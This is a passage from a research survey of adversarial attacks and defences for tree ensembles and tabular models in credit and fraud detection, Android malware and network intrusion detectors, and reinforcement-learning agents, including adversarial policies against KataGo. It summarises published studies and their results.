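Financial institutions often use tree ensembles, such as XGBoost and random forests, instead of neural networks. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a record, such as whether the debt ratio is above 0.28, and then outputs a score. An ensemble combines the scores of many trees.

If a tree in an XGBoost model splits on whether a ratio is above 0.28, lowering the ratio from 0.30 to 0.29 does not cross the split, but lowering it to 0.27 does, and the score may jump. Between thresholds the score is constant, so its gradient is zero. A gradient attack on XGBoost therefore leaves the record unchanged, which could easily be mistaken for robustness.

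Attackers can instead use search methods, which need only the model's outputs. An attacker who knows the trees can also exploit the fact that their output changes only when a feature crosses one of a finite number of thresholds. Kireev and colleagues recount that Kantchelian and colleagues used this fact in 2016 to express the attack on a tree ensemble as an integer optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

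Decision trees also need different defences, because standard adversarial training adjusts a network's weights by following gradients, whereas a tree is trained by choosing features and thresholds on which to split the records. Robust training methods for trees choose each split on the assumption that an attacker will push nearby records across the threshold. They may therefore prefer a split that separates the training records slightly less well if few records lie close to its threshold.

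The structure of trees also makes some robustness proofs easy. Suppose a model adds the scores from three trees and rejects any application with a total above zero. If the attacker can change each column only within fixed limits, and the lowest scores the application can reach in the three trees are 0.5, −0.1 and 0.2, then the total cannot fall below 0.6 and no permitted change will get the application approved. Kireev and colleagues object that separate limits for each column ignore the total cost of the changes, because an attacker who can afford any one of ten changes may not be able to afford all ten.

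In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked both kinds of tree ensemble with CAA, whose search stage works without gradients. They also tested neural networks and two foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. The table gives accuracy at predicting unpaid loans and detecting phishing addresses. STG was the most robust of the conventional neural networks on both tasks.

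| Model | Loans, no attack | Loans, attacked | Phishing, no attack | Phishing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | 97.4% | 16.3% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 95.9% | 48.3% |
| STG | 66.0% | 52.6% | 93.3% | 56.9% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 97.1% | 25.2% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 96.7% | 20.2% |

Tree models resist gradient attacks but are vulnerable to some other attacks. XGBoost, for example, was the most accurate model on ordinary phishing data but one of the weaker ones under attack.

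### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model learns from large numbers of synthetic tables before it is used on a real task. The user then supplies labelled records along with the new one, and the model predicts the missing label without further training. This saves a great deal of work, but the table shows that it did not make the models robust. Here too, testing with a gradient attack alone overstated robustness. TabICL kept 82.9% accuracy on phishing addresses under CAPGD, but only 20.2% under CAA.

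The figures in the table are for an attacker who can see the model's weights and the labelled records supplied to it. Transfer attacks needed neither and were sometimes just as effective. Altered loan records prepared on VIME, a conventional neural network, reduced accuracy to 9.9% for TabPFNv2 and 8.8% for TabICL, about the same as attacking them directly. Records prepared on TabPFNv2 cut the random forest's accuracy on loans from 64.6% to 30.8% but hardly affected STG, whose accuracy was still 65.0%. Because foundation models need little data, an attacker could use one as a substitute for a lender's model, though how well this worked would depend on what the lender used.

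Djilani and colleagues also tried a defence that keeps the model's weights fixed and replaces some of the records supplied to it with attacked versions, keeping their correct labels. On loans, this raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. They report 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG. That is higher than the ordinary STG's accuracy with no attack, so the adversarially trained network probably rejects more applicants in general.

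### What remains when invalid records are excluded

Researchers have often run an attack without applying the rules for valid records, then discarded the invalid ones. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether this measures robustness fairly by running the same gradient attack on the same neural network and varying only how it applies the rules.

One rule in the loan data fixes the monthly instalment:

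$$\text{instalment} = \frac{P\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1},$$

where $P$ is the amount borrowed, $r$ the monthly interest rate and $t$ the number of months. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14. If the attack lowers the loan to 9,000, the instalment has to fall to 298.93. An attack that knows nothing of the formula will almost never get this right by accident.

The table shows how many valid records changed the model's answer, averaged over three runs. In the last column, the attack could change only the fields that a customer might plausibly control.

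| Dataset | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Rules applied during the attack | Rules and limits on columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, only about 0.1% of the unrestricted attack's successes were valid. An attack that followed the rules from the start found hundreds of times as many valid successes, so filtering out the unrestricted attack's invalid successes makes the model look almost invulnerable when it is not. The test set contained about 26,800 loans, so 2,832 is roughly 11% of it.

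On loans, limiting the attacker to fewer columns produced more successes because the altered records no longer broke other rules. Before the limits, about 27% of the changed answers came from records that broke such a rule. Afterwards none did, and the total number of changed answers hardly moved. On the IEEE-CIS payments, the limits removed nearly all the successes, which suggests that the model relied mostly on columns a customer cannot change. A lender or payment company could use this kind of test to measure how much its own model depends on what customers tell it.

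The choice of procedure also affected which model looked best. Under a gradient-free attack on the IEEE-CIS data, the neural network ranked first and XGBoost last. The order reversed once Zeng and colleagues discarded the invalid records. The second ranking may not be right either, because it also came from an attack that did not constrain its records to be valid.

Fraud is so rare that accuracy is a poor measure of a model. In one of the card datasets, only 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, so a model that approved everything would be 99.83% accurate. Zeng and colleagues instead scored how well a model ranks bad records above good ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of bad records, which is 0.20 in the loan data. On that data, the neural network scored 0.308 normally and 0.105 under the attack with rules and column limits, which is worse than random.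 Adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.316, while clipping extreme values, a common form of input checking, left it at 0.105.

FraudBench counts any changed answer as a success, including when the model rejects a good loan it had approved, which no applicant would want. Its limit on the size of changes is also in standardised units, not money. The results therefore show that many valid changes can mislead these models, but not how many would earn a fraudster more than they cost.

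### Evidence from working systems

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that proposed new attacks. All 53 measured how often the attack fooled a model, and 44 considered whether the altered records were feasible, though often only in part. Only 28 studies dealt with relationships between columns, and 13 covered relationships, fixed columns and valid values together. Eleven considered whether a record would look plausible to an expert, and six whether it kept its original meaning. Nineteen tested the attack against at least one defence.

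Of the five studies on finance, Dyrmishi and colleagues single out one as an exception because it measured success by how much money the bank lost. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues carried out this 2020 study of credit scoring with a major bank. According to Simonetto and colleagues, it also showed that an altered record still has to look ordinary, because staff who check applications by hand could stop the attack. Experiments on a model alone omit that check. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, estimated that an attack would raise a loan portfolio's expected losses by about 5%, but the estimate used a representative dataset rather than a lender's accounts and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

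Little other evidence from working fraud or credit systems is public. TabularBench and FraudBench both rely on public datasets, and even these can lack information that researchers need. The publishers of one card-fraud dataset in FraudBench transformed nearly all its columns to protect confidentiality, so Zeng and colleagues could not write meaningful rules for it. Lenders also have good reason not to reveal which columns their models use. Zeng and colleagues cite a figure of $33.41 billion for the worldwide cost of card fraud in 2024, but that total does not separate fraud that deceived a model from fraud that succeeded in some other way.

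## Malware and network traffic: attacks that must still work as real objects

A malware scanner or network monitor computes all of its model's inputs from a program or from traffic, whereas a loan applicant supplies some of the inputs to a lender's model directly. An attacker therefore has to change the program or the traffic, keep it working, and accept whatever inputs result.

### Feature space and problem space

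The problem space is the set of real objects, such as files and connections. The feature space is the set of all lists of numbers that a model could receive. A feature mapping $\varphi$ computes the features $x = \varphi(z)$ of an object $z$. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, analysed the difficulty of getting from features back to an object. An attacker may find features that fool the model, but there may be no working object that has them.

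Turning altered features back into a working object is rarely a problem with digital images, because an attacker can set each pixel separately and follow the gradient back to the pixels. It is harder with programs. Drebin, a much-studied detector of malicious Android apps, uses a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a particular permission. Many different apps produce the same list, some lists match no working app, and the mapping from apps to lists has no gradient to follow.

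An intrusion detection system monitors a network for signs of attack, often using a summary of each connection. Suppose an ordinary file upload sends 12,000 bytes in 4 seconds, a rate of 3,000 bytes per second. A simple detector adds 1 point for every 1,000 bytes per second and 0.6 points for every second the connection lasts, so the upload scores 3 + 2.4 = 5.4.

Changing only the rate in the record to 2,000 bytes per second would lower the score to 4.4. But no upload could produce that record, because 12,000 bytes in 4 seconds is 3,000 bytes per second. To reach the lower rate, the sender has to spread the upload over 6 seconds. The score is then 2 + 3.6 = 5.6, which is higher than the original score.

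Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra duration a side-effect feature, meaning a change the attacker did not want but had to accept to keep the object valid. If $T$ is the alteration, $\delta$ the intended change in the features and $\eta$ the side effects, then

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta.$$

Side effects can help or hurt the attacker, and for software it is usually impossible to calculate them exactly in advance.

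The researchers also proved that a real attack can exist only if a successful attack exists in feature space, within limits that reflect what real objects allow. That feature-space attack guarantees a real one if the attacker can make every permitted feature change in a real object. Success in feature space is therefore weak evidence of a real threat unless someone also shows how to build the object.

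### Four conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues ask researchers to state four conditions for any attack in the problem space. The first is which transformations the attacker can make. For example, someone uploading a file can send it more slowly but cannot control how quickly the server replies.

The altered object must also still work, so the file still has to arrive intact. No general procedure can decide whether two versions of a program behave identically, so researchers have to rely on tests or on changes designed not to affect behaviour. One earlier Android attack broke most of the apps it altered.

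The result must be plausible to a person who inspects it. An upload that takes three days might get past the model but attract an administrator's attention.

Finally, the change must survive preprocessing, which is any cleaning done before the model receives its input. If a monitor removes padding before counting bytes, adding padding has no effect. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an attack on PDF scanners that depended partly on whether a file contained fonts, which was a poor sign that a file was malicious and one a defender could easily remove.

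### Laboratory results on malware classifiers

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. The targets were the malware detector Drebin and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker knew everything about both detectors. Every malicious app that the researchers' software managed to alter got past both.

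That 100% excludes apps on which the software crashed. The researchers checked that altered apps installed and started, but relied on the design of the attack to preserve the rest of their behaviour. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but this hardly made the attack less practical, so counting changed features had overstated the protection. The hardening also reduced detection of unaltered malicious apps. Sec-SVM detected 4,108 of 5,952, compared with 5,330 for Drebin.

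In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a weaker attacker who saw only the detector's verdict and could submit each app up to 20 times. The attacker first practised on a substitute detector. Across 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, 78.8% of malicious apps passed as harmless. Choosing among the same permitted changes at random succeeded 59.4% of the time. Much of the success therefore came from being able to try again.

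These rates cover only malware that the detectors originally caught. Even without an attack, the detectors missed 63.8% of malware from 2022, mainly because malware had changed since they were trained.

Adversarial training worked well against the changes it covered. It reduced the attack success rate to 9.9% for an attacker with full access, and to 16.3% for a different attack that the training had not used. But when the researchers trained detectors against only half of the available changes, the rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3% once the attacker could use all of them.

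A public contest at the 2025 SaTML machine-learning security conference compared Android malware detectors under the same rules. The two attack tests allowed detectors to flag at most 1% of harmless apps. The table shows how much malware four of the detectors caught, as reported in *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025).

| Detector | No attack | Up to 25 features changed | Up to 100 features changed | Real apps altered |
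|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 3.8% |

DeepTrust, which passes each app through a sequence of differently trained networks, won the feature-space test but detected only 19.9% of malicious apps under the strongest attack. Its developers also ran it on the altered apps, outside the official competition. It detected 77.7% of them, nearly all the malware it had caught before the alterations. The higher rate partly reflects the difficulty of altering real apps, but this attacker was also weaker and knew neither the model nor its features. In the feature-space test, the attacker could query the detector without limit and see its confidence scores.

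The contest also measured how well detectors handled newer apps without any attack. Drebin came first in that test, although the feature-space attack had reduced its detection rate to zero. Handling the natural evolution of malware evidently requires different qualities from resisting an attack.

### The case that attacks on intrusion detectors are impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a paper first released in 2023, doubt that most published attacks would work on a real network. They do not claim that learned detectors are safe, only that attackers face obstacles that most experiments leave out.

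Attacking an intrusion detector is difficult partly because its alerts go to the network's managers, so an outsider normally sees neither the model nor its outputs. Even an attacker who prepares the attack on a substitute model needs some idea of which features the target uses. An intruder who already controls the detector could find a working attack by trial and error, without using gradients.

Attackers also cannot change every feature of network traffic independently. They do not control features that describe the other side's replies, and they cannot lengthen a connection while shortening all the gaps between packets. The destination may not accept a packet whose header gives a false length. Even so, most research on attacks against intrusion detectors changes the features directly instead of the traffic itself.

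The third obstacle is retraining, because an attack calculated from one day's model may not work on the next day's. To test this, elShehaby and Matrawy built three detectors and retrained them daily on a mixture of new and earlier traffic, without any adversarial examples. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the first day's model and direct control of the features, then reused that model's gradients to attack the next two days' models. The table shows the detectors' accuracy under one of the three attacks they tried, a standard multi-step gradient attack.

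| Detector | Before the attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Linear classifier | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Retraining removed most of the damage. The fully connected network missed almost no malicious records before the attack, 50% on the day of the attack, 10% a day later and 14% the day after that.

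The experiment covered only three days of one dataset from 2018. Each new day was a large part of the training data, so the models probably changed more than a detector trained on months of data would. The attacker also did not try to prepare changes that would survive an update. The linear classifier's complete recovery is surprising because its successive versions learned from overlapping data and might be expected to share weaknesses.

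### Attacks without access to the detector

Transfer attacks could remove the need for access. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, include substitute models among the attacker's options, but caution that an attack may work in one setting and fail in another.

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) prepared eight kinds of attack on one substitute neural network and tried them on fifteen detectors. On average, 41% of the altered malicious records passed as normal traffic. That figure overstates the attacks' effect, because the detectors already missed 13% of unaltered malicious records. The substitute and the detectors were also trained on the same dataset, which an outsider would not normally have.

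Alatawi then trained an ensemble of decision trees on examples of the same eight attacks, which cut the success rate to 3%. The test did not include an adaptive attacker. The attacks changed only features, and Alatawi does not claim that anyone could produce these changes in real packets.

The Android experiments by McFadden and colleagues are better evidence on this point because their attack changed apps in ways designed to keep them working. Apps altered to evade a substitute detector got past the target detector 43.3% of the time without further attempts. The rate was 59.4% when the substitute had the same design and features as the target, but only 4.2% for one unusual detector when the substitute differed in design, features and training period.

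Some researchers have also transferred attacks using real traffic. In a 2023 study of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the attacker trained a substitute for the target model and never queried the target itself. elShehaby and Matrawy object that the study gave the attacker half of the target's training data.

An attacker can also make small random changes without a substitute model or any knowledge of the detector. In a 2024 study, Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi did this by adding random padding to real packets. elShehaby and Matrawy consider this the most practical known attack, but an unreliable one, since it may even make malicious traffic easier to detect. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score* (2024), they tested it on four models and found that it could reduce detection but had inconsistent effects. Choosing features for the detector that a sender cannot easily change mostly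 prevented the reduction.

Attackers therefore don't need access, but they cannot predict whether a given attempt will work. This is a serious drawback for someone who needs one particular intrusion to go unnoticed, but less so for someone who has thousands of infected machines and can tolerate losing some.

Dependent features also make attacks harder, but they don't always prevent them. The CAA attack on tabular data defeated a neural network while obeying all the rules that link the columns of botnet records, though it altered records rather than packets. The Android attacks went further by producing altered apps, which shows that side effects need not stop an attacker who modifies the object itself.

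### When retraining helps

Operators retrain detectors mainly because the things they detect keep changing. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 years of Android malware, found that long-term changes in malware made detectors less reliable. McFadden and colleagues tested whether these routine updates also protect against attacks. They simulated three years of monthly updates, each with 400 newly labelled apps, and kept the attacker's strategy fixed.

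| Detector | Ordinary performance (F1) | Attack success, full access in training | Attack success, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Updated monthly | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarially trained, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarially trained, updated monthly | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Same, with attacked apps in each update | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

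F1 here is a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses malware or raises false alarms. Updating the detectors almost doubled their F1 but barely affected the attack. Ordinary updates eroded the protection that detectors had gained from adversarial training, but including attacked apps in every update preserved it.

The experiment on network traffic tested a different kind of attacker, which may explain why its result seems to contradict this one. In that experiment, elShehaby and Matrawy reused changes calculated for an old model. In the Android study, the attacker reused a general strategy and could still submit each app up to 20 times to the updated detector. Retraining can stop a particular change from working while the strategy that produced it still works. It should therefore help most where the attacker gets no feedback, so the argument that retraining protects deployed systems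 depends heavily on the argument that attackers have little access to them. Random padding uses no gradients, and elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to make little difference to it.

### Are costly defences worth it?

If real attackers rarely have gradients, resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks may not be worthwhile. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, May 2026) tests whether a simple detector can do without such defences. It covers about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of the 2018 traffic dataset. The networks had one to five hidden layers, 12 to 123 features, and different activation functions, which determine how each unit responds to its input. The attacker had full knowledge and changed the features directly. An attack counted as successful if it turned any correct answer into a wrong one.

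The recommended detector has one hidden layer, 30 features and a ReLU activation, which outputs zero for any negative input. When attacks could change each numerical feature by up to half a standard deviation, the largest limit tested, they succeeded less than 30% of the time. With all 123 features, they succeeded more than 50% of the time against the four-layer ReLU network and more than 60% against the five-layer one, even though both had undergone adversarial training. The small detector took about 8 seconds to train, and its F1 score on unaltered traffic was above 99. Using only 12 features worsened both ordinary detection and resistance to some of the attacks.

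Part of this result follows from the arithmetic of the linear case. With the same limit on each feature, an attacker who can change 123 features can make about four times as much total change as one who can change 30. A real sender's power depends on which features the sender controls, not just how many.

ReLU's advantage is more doubtful. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute it to gradient masking, in which zero slopes hide adversarial examples without removing them, as in the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. The detector was not tested against gradient-free attacks, so its true robustness may be lower.

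The comparison also changed several things at once. It set a small ordinary network against large adversarially trained ones, without testing a small adversarially trained network. The results are a good reason to try a simpler detector before a complicated one, but adversarial training might still improve the simpler detector.

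## Reinforcement learning: false observations and hostile opponents

Developers often use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train programs that play games or control robots. The program, called an agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, which may be negative. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given an observation.

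Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode such as one game. The sum often gives later rewards less weight:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Nobody labels each action right or wrong, so researchers measure an attack by how much return the agent loses or by who wins the game.

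### One error can outweigh a hundred

An attack that causes fewer wrong actions can do more harm. Suppose that in an episode of 101 steps, a wrong action lowers the return by 0.1 in 100 of the states and by 11 in the remaining state. An attacker who causes errors in all 100 of the low-loss states lowers the return by 10, while a single error in the remaining state lowers it by 11. If success is measured by the share of wrong actions, the first attack has a success rate of 99% and the second 1%. Real episodes are more complicated, because one error can also take the agent into states it would otherwise never have visited and may not escape.

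In the first attacks on trained agents, reported in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) altered every image that agents received while playing four Atari video games, rather than choosing particular moments. Agents trained with each of three methods were vulnerable. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, changing each pixel value by at most 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more in many cases. The agents read four small screen images at a time, which gave the attacker 28,224 values to change, so tiny effects could add up as they do in a linear classifier.

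An attacker could make these smallest changes only by altering the numbers inside the agent's software, not the image on a real screen. Ordinary images store 256 levels of brightness, about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.001 disappears when software converts the image to that format. Large changes to a few pixels did even more damage. In Pong, a simple tennis game, one such change added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the shot. Attacks prepared on a different agent were weaker but still lowered scores considerably in most games.

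Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked only when the agent strongly preferred its best action to its worst. A strong preference suggests that the choice matters. In Pong, the preference is strong when the ball is about to reach the paddle and weak when it is far away. Across five Atari games, this method did as much damage as attacking every step while attacking only about 25% of them. The reduction is smaller than in the toy episode, presumably because a wrong action does serious harm more often in these games and because an agent's preference is only a rough guide to that harm.

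Lin and colleagues also tried to steer agents into a chosen state by planning a sequence of actions and altering each observation to make the agent take the next action. In three of the five games, this succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets up to 40 steps ahead. It worked less well in the two games with many randomly moving enemies, where the attacker's predictions were less accurate. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) likewise concluded that attacks on agents can be much more complex than attacks on image classifiers.

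### Acting on a false observation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave these attacks a formal definition. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent's task, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In a state-adversarial Markov decision process, an adversary $\nu$ also replaces the true state $s$ with a false observation $\nu(s)$ from an allowed set $B(s)$. The agent chooses its action $a_t$ from the false observation, but the environment responds to the true state. For a policy $\pi$, the adversary chooses the replacements that minimise the expected return:

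$$\tilde V_{\pi}(s) = \min_{\nu(\cdot)\,\in\, B(\cdot)} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t))\Big].$$

For a car that finds its position by satellite, the allowed set might contain every position within the receiver's margin of error. A car that trusts its reading completely could plan a route close to a wall and hit it.

In an ordinary decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other policy in every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a policy may not exist when an adversary controls the observations. For example, suppose an episode lasts one step and starts in state A or B. Going left earns 1 in A, going right earns 1 in B, and the other choices earn nothing. The adversary can make either state look like the other.

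| Policy | Return in A under attack | Return in B under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the observation | 0 | 0 |
| Always go left | 1 | 0 |
| Always go right | 0 | 1 |
| Choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The policy that would be perfect without an attack is the worst one under attack, because the adversary always shows the agent the wrong state. Only an agent that always goes left can earn 1 in A, and that agent earns nothing in B. No policy is best in both states, so the designer has to decide which state matters more. Choosing actions at random, which is never necessary in an ordinary decision process, becomes a sensible compromise.

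The example depends on allowing changes that alter the correct action. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv et al., 2025) uses a version of the model that excludes such changes. In that version, a policy that is best in every state does exist, and it is also the best policy when nobody attacks. The exclusion is like the usual assumption that a small change to a photograph doesn't change its true label. Excluding such changes is reasonable for a robot walking on flat ground, but less so for one near a ledge, where a few centimetres may change which step is safe.

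### Opponents that alter no input

An attacker often cannot falsify another agent's observations. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, note that a driver can change what another car's camera records by moving, but cannot make a building disappear. They therefore studied adversarial policies, which are opponents that make only legal moves and are trained to make a particular agent fail.

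The victims were simulated humanoid robots that competed one-on-one. Other researchers had trained them for at least 680 million steps by self-play, in which agents practise against copies or older versions of each other. The attacker could play against a victim as often as it liked but could not see the victim's internal numbers. The victim was frozen, meaning it no longer learned, so it behaved like part of the environment and the attacker could use ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for winning. Training the attacker took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim.

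In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner to its opponent's movements by fixing its view of the opponent at a typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, which is strong evidence that the adversary had won by influencing what the runner observed rather than by physically blocking it. Against a normal blocker, the blinded runner did worse, and the blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

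Blockers that moved at random or lay limp beat the runner less than 1% of the time, so the adversary's success in this contest depended on something more specific than unfamiliar behaviour. The result was less clear in a penalty shootout, where random and limp goalkeepers already won between 30% and 50% of the time.

The attack also had limits. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than ordinary opponents did. It did worse still when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary then controlled 15 of the victim's inputs instead of 24, though the two kinds of body also differ in other ways.

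Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A new adversary trained against the retrained runner then won at least as often as the first had, but it had to use physical contact, lying down where the runner would trip over it.

### A superhuman Go program

Those robots were far from expert, so they might have failed through lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, capture groups by surrounding them, and compete to control more of the board.

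KataGo combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that looks ahead through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits" to positions per move. KataGo plays at the level of top professionals without search and, at 4,096 visits per move, far better than any human.

The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. While planning, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network on any position but had no access to its weights. It would have learned little by losing every game, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

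The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game ends when both players pass, and the adversary tricked KataGo into passing while the computer scoring rules put the adversary ahead. After the researchers programmed KataGo not to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second adversary against this corrected version, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It exploited a weakness in KataGo's play itself, leading it to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing correction.

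| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Search helped, but it was not a practical defence. At ten million visits, each move took more than an hour on a powerful home computer, and the adversary still won most games. The figures in the last two rows come from only 50 games each, so they could easily be ten points too high or too low.

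The adversary lost to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. This shows that it beat KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw rather than by being a stronger player overall. The result is also evidence against the idea that an agent trained by self-play will find and fix its own mistakes because it always practises against an equal.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by other people on KGS, a public Go server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

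The expert's wins matter for judging the threat because the bot's operators had given him no special access. The computer adversary transferred poorly to two other strong programs, beating Leela Zero in only 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. A person who understood the attack could adapt it to an unfamiliar opponent much better than the program that found it.

### Three attempts to repair it

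KataGo's developer, David Wu, confirmed both weaknesses. In December 2022 he began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the ring strategy was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version at 32 visits. After further training against the new version, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still using the ring strategy.

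*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes later attacks on KataGo and tests two further defences. Wu had kept adding positions as players found new variants, until a few tenths of a percent of practice games started from these positions. A newly trained adversary still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version playing at 4,096 visits. Another won 91% of games against the same version at 512 visits without a ring. It induced KataGo to give away two stones, then relied on the rule against repeating a position to stop KataGo from recapturing. Wu added positions from both attacks in February 2024, but a new ring adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.

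For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the current adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

They also trained a separate adversary, which had taken no part in the nine rounds, with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. This stalled progress against the hardened program is the most encouraging result in the study, because the original adversary had quickly learned to beat KataGo with much more search once it could beat it with little.

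The third defence used a different type of neural network. Wu had suggested that KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, might have learned a way of judging a group's safety that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, it played at the level of the best humans. A ring adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

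The transformer result suggests that the convolutional design is probably not the only cause, though it comes from a single 16-layer network, and a deeper one might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, which all these programs use. An agent trained only against opponents with the same blind spot gets no training signal to correct it. Training a varied population of agents might avoid this, but neither Go study tried it.

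Training against a known attack took little computing and worked well in every case, while finding new attacks took much more. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues infer that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make KataGo robust. That may be right for Go, where every new attack is easy to recognise because the adversary wins.

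In 2023 Wu described KataGo as partially resistant to the ring strategy, which fits these results. KataGo resists the versions it has trained against, and a new adversary takes more effort to train than the first one did. The latest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. Finding out whether KataGo is still vulnerable would require training a new adversary against the current version, because its results against old adversaries have repeatedly been a poor guide to how it does against new ones.

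### The price of robust training

A Go program can become more robust without becoming weaker in ordinary play, because defending its ring-shaped groups of stones properly makes it better at Go. A robot that must allow for false sensor readings, however, may have to move more cautiously even when the readings are correct.

Early attempts to train agents on attacked observations gave weak or unstable results. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of Pong in which adversarial training raised the score under attack only from −21, the minimum, to −5, where the maximum is +21. They instead added a penalty whenever an allowed change to the observation would make the agent choose its actions very differently. With this method, the agent need not train on attacked episodes, so it can still learn the task.

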